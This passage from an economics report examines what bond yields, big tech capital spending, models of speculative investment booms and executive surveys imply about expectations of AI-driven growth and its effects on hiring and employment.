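Another possibility is that AI makes US government debt safer. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, point out that when growth speeds up, tax revenue rises much more than government spending. They estimate that an extra 0.1 points of productivity growth a year would raise the value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion and lower yields by about 0.7 points. The ten-year yield fell by 0.09 points over 15 days around the 17 releases they studied, which by their estimate means expected growth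 rose by about 0.013 points per release. Andrews and Farboodi's simple model instead implies that expected growth fell by 0.049 points, based on a yield decline of about the same size.

If investors thought US debt had become safer, the price of insurance against a US government default should have fallen too. Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in that price. They also considered whether good AI news makes firms want to borrow more, but that would have raised yields, and yields fell.

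They conclude that investors take transformative AI seriously, but that the bond data cannot show which explanation is right. This makes the model with one typical household risky for forecasting, because it predicts that optimism about AI raises interest rates. Several of the explanations that fit the yields depend on who receives the gains, which a model with one household cannot represent.

### What five firms' spending implies

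Jessica Wachter, a finance professor, and Jonathan Wachter, who works at the investment firm Point72, start from capital spending instead. The table shows total capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. The 2026 figure is based mostly on the companies' own forecasts, and the 2027 figure is the researchers' estimate.

| Year | Capital spending, $ billion | Relative to US GDP |
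|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 155 | 0.6% |
| 2024 | 226 | 0.8% |
| 2025 | 381 | 1.2% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 755 | 2.4% |
| 2027 (estimate) | 1,090 | 3.4% |

Some of this spending takes place outside the US, so the percentages are only a guide to its scale. For comparison, telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5% of GDP in the late 1990s.

Wachter and Wachter ask how much more productive AI capital must have become for this spending to break even. They assume that AI equipment wears out at 25% a year and that investors require a 15% return, so each $100 of capital has to earn $40 a year. Each additional dollar of capital earns less than the one before, so firms keep adding capital until another $100 would earn only $40 a year. If AI becomes J times as productive, they reach that point with J times as much capital.

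The calculation then has three steps:

1. In 2022, the firms were only replacing equipment that wore out. If $155 billion was 25% of their capital, they had $620 billion of it.
2. After the jump in productivity, they want J × $620 billion. In the first year they replace worn-out equipment and buy all the extra capital. In the next three years they replace 25% of the larger stock each year.
3. Total spending is therefore 620 × [0.25 + (J − 1) + 0.75·J]. The five firms' spending from 2024 to 2027 adds up to $2,452 billion, which gives J = 2.7.

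The result depends heavily on the estimate for 2027. With only the spending from 2024 to 2026, the same method gives a jump of about 2.0. Wachter and Wachter say in slides for the paper that the jump is between 3.4 and 5.0 if firms buy the extra capital at the end of the period, which is closer to the pattern in the data, instead of at the beginning.

The 2.7-fold jump applies only to the AI sector, which made up about 3% of the economy before the boom, so it raises GDP by about 5% by 2030 if nothing else changes.

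### How a mere chance of a boom raises investment

Wachter and Wachter also assume that further jumps of the same size may follow. Firms have to decide how much capital to have next year before they know whether a jump will happen. If it does, each dollar of capital earns J^(1−α) times as much, where α is the share of output that goes to the owners of capital. With α at one third and J at 2.7, that is 1.93 times as much. If the probability of a jump is p, firms expect their capital to earn

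Ω = (1 − p) + p·J^(1−α)

times as much as it would without any chance of a jump. They respond by adding capital until the expected return is back at the required level, which means multiplying their capital by

Ω^(1/(1−α))

With a 10% chance, Ω is 0.9 + 0.1 × 1.93, or 1.093. Raising this to the power 1.5 gives 1.14, so firms want 14% more capital. This is more than the 9% rise in Ω because the return falls by only two thirds of a percent for each 1% of capital they add.

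| Chance of a 2.7-fold jump next year | Extra capital firms want now |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 14% |
| 25% | 37% |
| 50% | 78% |
| 100% | 169% |

If firms see a 50% chance of the jump, the AI capital they want rises from $1,669 billion to $2,966 billion, even though AI has not improved. If the jump doesn't happen, they have about $1.3 trillion more than they need. A forecaster who sees unused data centers therefore can't conclude that the firms were irrational, because building them may have been a good bet that did not pay off.

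Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance of a jump in 2029 and another 50% chance in 2030. This gives three scenarios:

| Scenario | Further jumps | Probability | Extra GDP by 2030 | AI's share of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58% | 39% |

Wachter and Wachter's range of 5 to 58 points of extra GDP growth depends on an assumed probability, because the investment data provide only the size of the jump. They chose 50% because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty, and they cite forecasts that disagree widely about when general AI will arrive. The top of the range therefore depends more on that assumption than on the firms' spending.

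Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* recommends treating the moderate scenario as the most useful for decisions and the other two as unlikely extremes. This advice is reasonable because the data provide little evidence about further jumps, but it departs from the paper's own assumptions, which imply a 75% chance of at least one more jump.

### Other beliefs that fit the same spending

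To get the figure of 2.7, Wachter and Wachter assume that the jump had already happened by 2024 and that firms weren't expecting another. But the formula for desired capital shows that firms would want just as much capital if they believed something quite different:

| Belief | Size of the jump |
|---|---|
| It has already happened | 2.7-fold |
| It has a 90% chance of happening next year | 2.9-fold |
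| It has a 50% chance of happening next year | 4.9-fold |
| It has a 10% chance of happening next year | 33-fold |

Firms may also believe that AI has already brought some gains and may bring more. Suppose AI has already made their capital 1.9 times as productive, and they see a 50% chance of another jump of that size. They again want 2.7 times as much capital. If the second jump never happens, GDP rises by a little under 3% instead of 5%. Wachter and Wachter agree that this kind of anticipation would lower their estimate of the first jump.

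Managers could also be wrong, as they were in the late 1990s, when telecommunications firms laid far more fiber-optic cable than customers turned out to need. If they are, the 2.7 would accurately reflect what managers believe but would be a bad forecast of what AI will do, which is why economists also build models of overoptimistic investors.

Competition between firms could produce the same spending even if they weren't very optimistic about AI. Suppose a company earns $30 billion a year from its customers and expects a rival with better AI to take a third of that revenue. It would spend up to $10 billion a year to prevent the loss, even if it thought AI would add nothing to the economy. Each company may also expect to win most of the market, though at most one can.

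Wachter and Wachter tested part of this objection by applying their method to each company separately, as if it would be the only survivor. The jumps ranged from 2.0-fold for Amazon to 6.1-fold for Oracle. So each company's spending requires a large gain, but the test doesn't show whether the company expects AI to create that gain or expects to take it from competitors.

Other motives would cause capital spending to understate the gains managers expect. Cautious managers invest less than the likely return justifies, and firms that want to keep prices high may deliberately limit capacity.

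The figures may also reflect what the firms' customers believe. Wachter and Wachter's estimate for Amazon in 2027 relies partly on the company's agreements to supply computing power to OpenAI and Anthropic. When a cloud company builds a data center to fill an AI company's order, the beliefs that matter most are those of the AI company and its investors.

### How far this is from Acemoglu's estimate

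Wachter and Wachter's moderate scenario, a GDP gain of 5.4% by 2030, is about 3.5 to 4.7 times as large as Acemoglu's estimate of 1.16% to 1.56% over ten years, and it arrives sooner. They describe even this scenario as ten times larger than task-based estimates such as Acemoglu's 0.66%, but that figure is for total factor productivity, not GDP. Their moderate scenario lies between Korinek and colleagues' modest and substantial scenarios for 2030, of 1.6% and 8.3%.

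The two calculations also measure different things. Acemoglu estimated what AI could do from experiments with early tools, while Wachter and Wachter estimated what managers think it can do. His estimate is much too low if the managers are right, but if he is right, the firms are making an enormous mistake or spending to take business from one another. The investment data alone can't show which of these is true. Managers probably know more about the latest AI models than anyone who relies on experiments from 2023, but they also have more reason to be optimistic.

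### Why yields can stay low while firms spend

On a March 2026 Mercatus Center podcast, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Halperin discussed why the growth Silicon Valley expected from AI was not yet showing up in interest rates.

Wachter and Wachter's model offers one explanation. They assume a 4% chance each year after 2030 of another jump. In a version of the model where AI makes up almost the whole economy, each jump nearly doubles consumption, so the jumps add about 3.7 points to average growth. With a curvature of 1, the simple rule would add the same 3.7 points to the interest rate. In their model the rate rises by only about half a point, because people who dislike risk will accept a low return on bonds, which are most valuable in the 96% of years without a jump, when people are poorer.

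Inferences from share prices, such as the 4% figure, also depend on the return that shareholders require. Companies in the S&P 500 pay dividends of about 1% of their share price. Wachter and Wachter assume that shareholders require a total return of about 8%, so dividends have to grow by about 7% a year. A 4% chance of a 2.7-fold jump produces that growth on average. If shareholders accepted 6%, dividends would need to grow by only 5%, and the chance of a jump would be about 3%.

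Yields may also be low because bond investors do not share the managers' beliefs. Suppose they did, and gave the moderate, transformative and singularity scenarios the probabilities that Wachter and Wachter use. If curvature is 1, consumption rises in line with GDP and there are no further gains after 2030, the ten-year real interest rate would be about 2 points higher than without AI. The 30-year rate would be only 0.7 points higher, because gains that stop in 2030 raise average growth less over 30 years. A difference that small is easy to miss when nobody knows exactly how patient people are, so ten-year yields are a better place to look for signs that investors expect a boom this decade.

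## Investment booms when investors learn or overreact

Managers who overestimate AI may still change the economy permanently, because the data centers they build remain after share prices fall. This depends on how long their optimism lasts, so a forecaster needs a rule for how investors revise their beliefs as well as an estimate of what they believe today. Ricardo Caballero modeled this problem, and between January and July 2026 he reversed the model's conclusion about rational investors.

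### Two versions of the same model

*Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) describes an economy that can settle with either a little capital or a lot. If investors all become optimistic together, share prices jump, firms invest more and AI spreads. The owners of capital get richer and save more, so they accept a lower return, which justifies the high prices. If investors then lose confidence, prices and investment fall, the economy slides back, and their pessimism also proves correct. Investors have rational expectations throughout, so that assumption allows two different forecasts for the same technology. Caballero presents this as a possibility and does not claim that current share prices fully fit it.

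In the July version, an economy that starts with little capital stays that way if investors are rational. A high-capital economy would still sustain itself once it existed, but reaching it requires investors to temporarily overestimate the return on capital. A forecaster who assumes rational expectations and starts from the low-capital economy will now predict no boom.

Caballero also changed how he calculates owners' consumption, from a formula based only on their wealth in January to the income left over after investment in July. The July method limits how high prices can go before owners have nothing left to consume.

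### Why rational investors stay put

Caballero illustrates the July model with numbers that he did not fit to data. Firms invest more when the stock market values capital highly. The measure is q, the market value of capital divided by the cost of replacing it:

growth of capital = 0.4·ln(q) − 0.05

The 0.05 is yearly depreciation. Capital stays constant when q is 1.13 and grows by about 2% a year when q is 5% higher.

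Normally each new machine earns less than the last, because there are too few workers to use it. AI capital does work that people used to do, so it supplies the missing labor. Once firms start using AI, a unit of capital earns 8.9% of its replacement cost a year, and this return stays constant as capital grows. Returns start falling again when AI reaches a limit, which could be a shortage of data or electricity, or the amount of change organizations can absorb.

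The income from AI's work goes to the owners of capital, who save more as they get richer. In the long run they require an interest rate of

7% ÷ (1 + wealth)

where wealth is q times the capital stock. To keep capital in place, its income also has to cover depreciation. The table compares what capital earns with what owners require, when q is at its normal level.

| Capital stock | What happens there | Income, % | Income owners require, % |
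|---|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | Low resting point | 9.11 | 9.11 |
| 1.19 | Firms start to use AI | 8.90 | 9.04 |
| 1.28 | Threshold | 8.90 | 8.90 |
| 1.44 | AI reaches its limit | 8.90 | 8.68 |
| 1.53 | High resting point | 8.56 | 8.56 |

When the capital stock is between 1.15 and 1.28, capital earns less than owners require, so rational investors have no reason to add more. Between 1.28 and 1.53, it earns more than they require, and the economy keeps growing without help. Caballero shows that rational investors at 1.15 cannot simply bid prices up and wait. If the starting price is anything other than the normal one, owners eventually either have nothing left to consume or accumulate wealth they never spend.

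### How long the optimism has to last

In the July model, investors start out believing that capital pays 5 percentage points a year more than it does. They see noisy evidence and revise their estimate by Bayesian learning. If the evidence shows no extra return, their estimate after t years is

perceived extra return = 5% ÷ (1 + h·t)

where h is the speed of learning. It equals the investors' initial uncertainty divided by the noise in a year of evidence, both measured as variances. With h = 0.05, investors treat their starting belief as if it summarized 20 years of data. With h = 1, it counts for only one year of data, so a single disappointing year halves their estimate. At every date they price capital as if their current estimate were permanent. GATE's planner, by contrast, takes into account that it will learn more later.

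| Years since the start | Perceived extra return, slow learning (h = 0.05) | Fast learning (h = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 4.8% | 2.5% |
| 4 | 4.2% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 3.3% | 0.45% |
| 16 | 2.8% | 0.29% |

Investors who learn slowly push the capital stock past the threshold, while investors who start with the same belief but learn quickly do not. The threshold is 11% above the starting capital stock. Even if owners consumed nothing and invested all their income, capital would grow by at most 2.5% a year under Caballero's numbers, so reaching the threshold would take at least four years.

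A belief in an extra return of 0.29 points would be enough to complete the transition if it never faded. Fast learners expect more than that for about 16 years, but for most of that time their optimism is too weak to raise prices much above normal, and capital grows too slowly. Caballero proves that if learning is fast enough, no starting belief within the model's limits is enough to complete the transition.

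The outcome therefore depends on when investors give up their belief. If they give up when the capital stock is 1.35, prices fall, but capital earns more than owners require, so they go on replacing and adding to it. If they give up at 1.25, prices fall below the level at which firms replace worn-out equipment, and the capital stock shrinks back to 1.15. Real evidence is noisier than in these two runs, so a couple of lucky or unlucky years could determine whether an economy crosses the threshold.

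To use this model, a forecaster would need to know how sure investors are of their beliefs, which surveys rarely ask, and how close the economy is to a threshold nobody can observe. Caballero notes that the actual economy may already be partway through such a transition. If it had passed the threshold, a forecaster could assume rational expectations and still predict the high-capital outcome.

How fast capital wears out also matters. Caballero assumes 5% a year, which leaves 77% of the equipment after five years without replacement. Wachter and Wachter assume 25% a year for AI equipment, which would leave less than a quarter. A failed AI boom would leave behind buildings and power connections but few useful chips.

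### Who gains and who loses

Caballero's parameters imply the following differences between the two resting points.

| | Low capital | High capital | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.314 | 0.348 | +11% |
| Wage | 0.210 | 0.217 | +3.5% |
| Workers' share of output | 66.7% | 62.3% | −4.4 points |
| Owners' consumption | 0.040 | 0.044 | +12% |
| Real interest rate | 3.0% | 2.6% | −0.5 points |

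Wages rise because firms add ordinary capital along with AI, so each worker has more equipment. Wages stay flat while AI is spreading and rise again once it has reached its limit. They never fall below their starting level, even if the boom fails.

Owners fund the boom by consuming less, and they value their capital as if it will earn an extra return that never comes. When the belief fades, the price of their capital falls too. If the boom succeeds, owners eventually consume more than before, but the gain may not make up for their earlier losses.

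The protection for workers depends on the model's assumptions that they own no shares, have no pensions and never lose their jobs. In an actual crash, construction workers and data center suppliers would lose work, and people with retirement savings would share the owners' losses.

The two versions also differ on interest rates. In the January version, the return that owners require falls during the boom. In the July version, the real interest rate rises until investors' optimism fades, then drops below its old level. Caballero interprets the fall in long-term bond yields around AI model releases as news about that lower final rate.

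### Booms that end without bad news

In Caballero's July model, a boom ends because the evidence disappoints. Lubos Pástor and Pietro Veronesi's *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009) explains how prices can rise and then fall even if the technology works and investors are rational. At first nobody knows how productive the technology will be, but few firms use it, so its failure would hurt only a small part of anyone's savings. As good news arrives, prices rise and more firms adopt it. Eventually its failure would hurt the whole economy, and investors require a higher return for bearing that risk, so prices fall.

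Suppose a share pays a dividend of $1 that grows by 5% a year. If investors require an 8% return, the share is worth 1/(0.08 − 0.05), or about $33. If they then require 10%, it is worth $20, a fall of 40% with no change in expected dividends. Pástor and Veronesi found price patterns of this kind during the spread of American railroads before 1861 and of the internet in the 1990s. Investors could not have predicted either fall, because they did not know in advance that the technology would succeed.

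Diagnostic expectations exaggerate the latest news, which leads firms to overinvest and then cut back sharply. Suppose a firm wants capital in proportion to expected profits, has 100 units and loses 10% a year to wear. News then justifies expecting 20% higher profits. Rational managers buy 30 units this year, 10 to replace worn-out capital and 20 to expand, and 12 the next year. Managers who overreact as much as economists typically estimate expect 38% higher profits and buy 48 units this year. A year later the news is old and their forecast returns to 20%. They now have more capital than they need, so they buy nothing, even though profits are rising exactly as the news implied.

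In *Real Credit Cycles*, Bordalo and colleagues put this belief rule into a model of firms that borrow to invest and may default. Lenders overreact too, so they charge too little for loans in good times. The economists chose ten of the model's parameters to match 16 statistics, most of them from 493 US firms. They estimate overreaction at 0.91, with a standard error of 0.20. Rational expectations would require a value of zero, so they fit badly. The economists also fitted a version with rational managers and lenders.

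| Statistic | Data | Overreacting beliefs | Rational expectations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical swing in average credit spread, points | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Correlation of credit spread with output | −0.24 | −0.31 | −0.62 |
| Typical swing in a firm's investment, % of capital | 6.7 | 6.5 | 4.1 |
| Correlation of profits and investment | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Correlation of investment and borrowing | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.45 |

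The credit spread is the extra interest that firms pay compared with a safe borrower. Its swings are the best evidence in the table for overreaction, because the economists did not use them to estimate the model. The last row is evidence against the model, because firms in the model borrow for nearly every investment boom, unlike actual firms.

Bordalo and colleagues calculated how far productivity would have to fall in their model to raise credit spreads from 1.6% before the 2008 crisis to 4.5% during it. With overreacting beliefs, the required fall was close to the actual one. The same fall hardly moved spreads when beliefs were rational. The model is also much more stable when managers overreact but lenders are rational. An AI boom that companies fund from profits should therefore be less fragile than one that relies on cheap debt.

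In this model, excess optimism lasts only about a year unless more good news arrives. A boom as long as the current one would need increasingly good news, and it could end as soon as AI progress only matched expectations.

### Do managers act on what they expect?

These accounts of booms matter for a forecast only if expectations affect investment. Nicola Gennaioli, Yueran Ma and Andrei Shleifer tested this in *Expectations and Investment* (2016), using Duke University's quarterly survey of chief financial officers (CFOs). Companies whose CFOs expected faster profit growth planned to invest more and then did invest more. The CFOs' expectations helped explain investment even after the economists accounted for each company's market value.

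The CFOs' errors were also predictable. After a year of good profits, they overestimated the next year's. Bordalo and colleagues found the same kind of error in the profit forecasts that managers publish, so the error does not seem to come from the wording of one survey.

The study does not prove that beliefs cause investment, since a company with a promising project has reason both to expect more profit and to spend more. It also covers forecasts of ordinary profits a year ahead, while AI's largest gains may be much further off. But the study suggests a gap in Caballero's model, in which investment depends only on market value. If managers also act on their own expectations, a fall in share prices may not stop them from building.

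Industry data are consistent with such booms and busts. Across 111 US industries, Bordalo and colleagues found that high investment predicted disappointing profits the next year. In industries where the predictable disappointment was one standard deviation larger, investment then fell by an extra 39% of tangible assets. Part of this pattern could be ordinary ups and downs in business, although the economists accounted for current profits.

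### The case that demand justifies the boom

AI companies' sales are growing extremely fast. The combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic (recent revenue scaled up to a year) rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August (You and Bye, *An update on AI's most important number*, 2026). Since then, Anthropic has reported a run rate of about $81 billion at the end of October (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026), and OpenAI was approaching $70 billion in late September (Mills, *Scoop*, Axios, 2026). Together that is about $150 billion, five times the figure at the start of the year.

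Computing capacity also seems scarce. Thoelcke's *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (2026) reports that companies renting out AI chips say customers are lined up for years, even as analysts trim their forecasts of AI spending. According to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), Microsoft cut its planned 2026 spending by $5 billion because of late deliveries, not weak demand.

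Sales may still be too low to justify the investment. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend $720–740 billion in 2026. If each $100 of AI capital has to earn $40 a year, as Wachter and Wachter assume, the 2026 spending has to bring in about $290 billion a year. The two AI companies' revenue is about half of that, and it also has to pay for staff and electricity. But part of the capital serves advertising, search and ordinary cloud customers.

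Anthropic needs to grow to meet its own contracts. It has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and expects $451.6 billion of the cost by the end of 2030. That is more than $105 billion a year, well above its current revenue. In September its prospectus listed $518 billion of computing commitments that it largely cannot cancel (Dina 2026, *'We must pay Google the difference'*). Anthropic warns in its latest filing that its growth may slow sharply (Ehsan 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*).

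So the waiting lists for chips are weaker evidence than they look. Some of the customers are AI companies ordering based on revenue they expect, and their orders show only that they are optimistic. Their actual revenue from their own customers is better evidence.

The demand case would be weaker if data centers sat idle, chip rental prices fell, or AI companies' revenue slowed well before their commitments came due. AI companies asking suppliers to renegotiate contracts would be a clear sign that they had expected too much.

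### The case that the boom must fail

Storm, an economist at Delft University of Technology, thinks the AI boom is a bubble about to burst. In April, he listed four warning signs in *Russell's Teapot* (Storm, 2026): AI companies short of cash, a price war between them, trouble among private lenders exposed to software firms and data centers, and high inflation with weak growth. But he argued that the boom would fail even without them, because AI will raise productivity too little to pay for the investment. In his view, the time AI saves goes largely into supervising it and correcting its errors.

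As evidence, Storm cited a survey of 6,000 firms in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. Around 80% of those using generative AI reported no measurable effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. This is a serious objection to claims that AI has already transformed business, but it is weaker evidence about the future, because firms used much less capable tools for most of that period. Storm also stated as fact that language models cannot reason, but by November they were helping to prove mathematical theorems.

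The growth in revenue since April makes it seem unlikely that the market is about to collapse for lack of customers. If there is a price war, usage has grown fast enough to offset the lower prices. But some firms may be buying AI for fear of missing out, and growing revenue doesn't guarantee a profit. Anthropic lost $42 billion in 2025, although $34 billion of that was an accounting charge.

Storm's warning about inflation has held up better. Inflation accelerated in October, and Federal Reserve officials signaled higher interest rates. But a slump caused by high rates or failing lenders would not prove him right about productivity, because it could happen even if AI worked well.

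His central claim would look wrong if business customers kept renewing and expanding their contracts for several years at prices that covered the AI companies' costs. The evidence against it would be even more direct if productivity grew faster in the industries that use AI most than in similar industries that use it little.

### Both could be partly right

Wang and Chen (2026) argue in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some parts of the market. In May 2026, they judged that the largest public infrastructure companies, including chipmakers, had solid support from revenue. They saw signs of a bubble in highly valued private AI developers, application companies with thin profits, and speculative data center projects.

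They measure possible overpricing as a gap: the log of a share's price minus the log of its estimated value. If a share costs $150 and an analyst values it at $100, the gap is 0.41. But if the analyst has left out a future product worth $50 per share, the share is worth $150 and the true gap is zero. A positive gap can therefore mean either that investors overvalue the share or that the analyst undervalues it.

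Anthropic's market value was about $1.2 trillion in late November, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026), a newsletter piece. A mature company that keeps a quarter of its revenue as profit and is worth 25 times its yearly profit would need about $190 billion in yearly revenue to justify that value, more than twice Anthropic's current rate. The price will seem reasonable to investors who expect Anthropic's revenue to double again within a year or two, but not to those who expect growth to stall.

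In Caballero's model, a fall in share prices does not settle the argument either, because what matters is whether firms keep investing afterward. At the end of October, worries about AI spending helped cut $1 trillion from the value of the Nasdaq 100 (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). The four companies barely changed their spending plans, but they announced them as prices were falling, so the plans do not yet show how managers respond. Their 2027 budgets will be better evidence, and whether they replace today's chips when they wear out would be better still.

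## What firms expect from AI, and how that changes hiring

Expected improvements in AI can affect whom firms hire as well as what they build, because hiring is an investment that a firm earns back over the years an employee stays. Suppose a new employee costs 20,000 to recruit and train, and then brings in 8,000 a year more than their pay. If the employee stays five years, the firm gets back 40,000, a profit of 20,000. If the firm expects AI to take over the job in two years, it expects to get back only 16,000 and lose 4,000, so it doesn't hire. Hiring can therefore fall before AI can do the work.

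A job in this example has to last two and a half years to pay for itself, and firms are rarely sure whether it will. Suppose a firm needs the position for five years and sees a probability p that AI will take it over after two. Hiring now earns, on average,

40,000 − 24,000·p − 20,000

This is positive as long as p is below 83%. But the firm may do better by waiting if it will know in a year whether AI is coming. It can then hire only if AI isn't coming, making 12,000 over the remaining four years, and otherwise lose nothing. When p is 75%, hiring now earns 2,000 on average and waiting earns 3,000. Waiting is better whenever p is above two thirds, so uncertainty can stop a firm from hiring even when it expects the hire to pay off.

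The firm has already paid the 20,000 for its current employees, so it gains from keeping them for as long as they bring in 8,000 a year. Expecting AI should therefore reduce hiring first and cause layoffs only when AI arrives. A firm can still shrink quickly without layoffs. If a fifth of its staff leave each year and it replaces nobody, 100 employees become 80 after one year and 64 after two.

### What executives expect

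*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69% of the firms used AI. More than 90% of executives said that AI had not affected employment at their firm over the previous three years, and 89% saw no effect on productivity, measured as sales per employee.

Storm used this survey as evidence that the AI boom must fail, but relied on the executives' answers about the past. The same executives expected that over the next three years AI would, on average, raise their firms' productivity by 1.4%, raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7%.

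Firms could cut 0.7% of their jobs over three years without anyone noticing. If a fifth of staff leave each year, a firm with 100 jobs hires about 60 replacements in that time, and it can make the cut by leaving one vacancy in 85 unfilled. AI News reported that UK executives expected about two thirds of their cuts to come from slower hiring.

Yotzov and colleagues calculate that a 0.7% cut means about 1.75 million fewer jobs across the four countries by 2028. That total looks too low, because US executives alone expected a 1.2% cut, or about 1.9 million of roughly 160 million US jobs. The weighting is probably the reason. Bunn, one of the economists, explains in slides on the survey that the four-country average weights each national survey by its number of responses, so the US counts for less than its share of jobs.

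The economists surveyed executives because AI is too new for past trends to be a reliable guide, and nobody knows enough about every industry to forecast them all. Executives know their own firms, but their answers don't add up to a forecast for the whole economy. A manager who plans to use AI to win customers from a rival will forecast higher output, and the rival may not see the loss coming. The survey also can't include firms that don't exist yet, which may hire some of the people that today's firms don't.

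### The gap between executives and employees

Yotzov and colleagues also asked US employees the same questions in a separate survey. The table compares what US executives and employees expect over the next three years. The last row follows from the other two, since output is employment times output per employee.

| Expected effect of AI on their firm | US executives | US employees |
|---|---|---|
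| Productivity | +2.25% | +0.92% |
| Employment | −1.2% | +0.5% |
| Output (calculated) | +1.0% | +1.4% |

The two groups roughly agree about output but disagree about how many people firms will need to produce it. Across the US economy, the gap in expected employment would be about 2.7 million jobs. The paper's abstract compares the employees' +0.5% with the four-country average of −0.7%, which understates the gap between the two US groups.

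The surveyed employees and executives don't necessarily work at the same firms, so their answers don't show disagreement within firms. Executives' answers are better evidence of what firms plan to do, because executives decide how many people to hire. Employees may know better how much of their own work AI can do. A model with rational expectations leaves out the difference between the two groups' expectations, but firms may be planning to hire less while workers see no reason to prepare for it.

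### Which jobs firms expect to cut

*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a second US survey of 734 financial executives, conducted around the end of 2025. The executives expected AI to reduce employment by less than 0.4% in 2026, or about 502,000 jobs (95% confidence interval 262,000 to 741,000). Three years at that pace would come close to the 1.2% in the other survey. The Atlanta Fed worked on both surveys, so they are not fully independent.

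Firms with at least 500 employees expected AI to cut their employment by 0.7%, while smaller firms expected almost no change. Finance and high-skill services account for about three quarters of the expected losses. Half of the executives said AI would not replace any roles at their firm, and 44% described roles it would replace. The executives expected routine clerical work's share of jobs to fall by more than 2 percentage points by 2028, partly offset by growth in technical roles.

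Expectations about AI should affect entry-level hiring the most, because beginners take longer to earn back their cost. Suppose an experienced hire and a beginner each cost 20,000 and bring in 40,000 over five years, but in the first two years the experienced hire brings in 16,000 and the beginner only 6,000. If AI takes over the job after two years, the firm loses 4,000 on the experienced hire and 14,000 on the beginner.

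For *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) asked managers at 1,435 German firms in manufacturing and the information economy how the availability of AI would change hiring over the next two years. The survey ran between June and August 2026.

| Expected effect of AI on hiring | Entry-level staff | Experienced staff |
|---|---|---|
| Less hiring | 31.3% | 24.9% |
| No effect | 63% | 65% |
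| More hiring | 5.5% | 10.1% |

Rost and Stephany predicted that managers would plan to hire more experienced people, who could check AI's work. Managers instead expected to hire fewer experienced people and fewer junior people. The survey shows how many firms expect a change but not how many people it would affect, so a few firms that hire many people could outweigh many that cut back slightly.

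In an experiment within the survey, managers imagined that their firm needed more capacity for entry-level work in the long term. For a random half, the work was standardized, such as maintaining data or answering routine customer questions. For the rest, it required judgment and independent problem-solving. On a scale from 1 to 5, managers with standardized work rated their likelihood of using AI instead of hiring at about 3.2, and managers with complex work rated it about half a point lower. So the choice between AI and hiring depends on the tasks beginners do as well as on how long beginners take to pay off.

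Managers' answers about AI may partly reflect how their business is doing. Among firms whose revenue was falling and which expected it to keep falling, 41.9% expected AI to reduce entry-level hiring, compared with 28.5% among firms whose revenue was neither steadily rising nor steadily falling. Struggling firms may be turning to AI to save money, or their managers may be blaming AI for cuts they would make anyway. In the second case, surveys overstate AI's effect on jobs.

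A European Central Bank survey of euro-area firms seems to point the other way. Firms making significant use of AI expected their employment to grow by 1.3 points more over the next 12 months than firms that didn't use it (ECB, 2026). Firms planning to invest in AI were also more likely to expect employment growth, even after the ECB accounted for their other investment plans. But these comparisons between firms don't show what managers thought AI would do to employment, because successful firms can better afford both AI and new staff. The horizon may matter too, since the ECB notes that many German companies in an ifo Institute survey expected AI to lead to some job cuts over five years.

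### Were firms right about using AI?

The longest record of AI expectations comes from the U.S. Census Bureau, which regularly asks firms whether they use AI and whether they expect to within six months. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, by Highfill and Samuels, compares these expectations with what firms reported six months later. The average difference was within 2 percentage points, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*. AI use at first grew more slowly than firms expected, then faster, and recently at about the expected rate.

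In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter over six months, but it grew by 14%, TechInformed reported. A forecast of no change would have been almost as accurate. Firms' forecasts were much better by late 2025. Around the end of that year, 18% of firms used AI, and firms' answers implied that 22% would within six months, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026). The share in the second quarter of 2026 was just over 21%, so the firms' forecast was about 1 point too high, while a forecast of no change would have been 3 points too low.

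These errors don't show a lasting bias, because they changed direction. They are consistent with firms learning how useful AI is to them, but Highfill and Samuels say confirming this will take more years of data. The record also has a break in November 2025, when the Census Bureau began asking about AI use in any business function instead of only in producing goods or services. That change almost doubled the share of firms that reported using AI.

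Firms also choose whether to use AI, so they should find that easier to predict than its effect on employment. Highfill and Samuels studied industries where firms had adopted AI between 2016 and 2018 to automate work that people did. Labor's contribution to output growth in those industries did not fall by a statistically significant amount relative to other industries. AI was far less capable then than it is today, and industry averages could hide changes within firms, but the result is a reason to be cautious about assuming that plans to automate will lead to job losses.

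### Effects on employment so far

The Census Bureau has twice asked firms that use AI how it affected their total employment over the previous six months. Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026) compares the two rounds.

| Effect on total employment | December 2023 – February 2024 | November 2025 – February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Increased | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| Decreased | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| No change | 94.6% | 95.7% |

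Almost nothing changed in two years, although AI improved a great deal. But among the 10% of AI users who said AI had taken over tasks from employees, the share reporting that it had taken over a large number of tasks rose from 2.4% to 7.1%.

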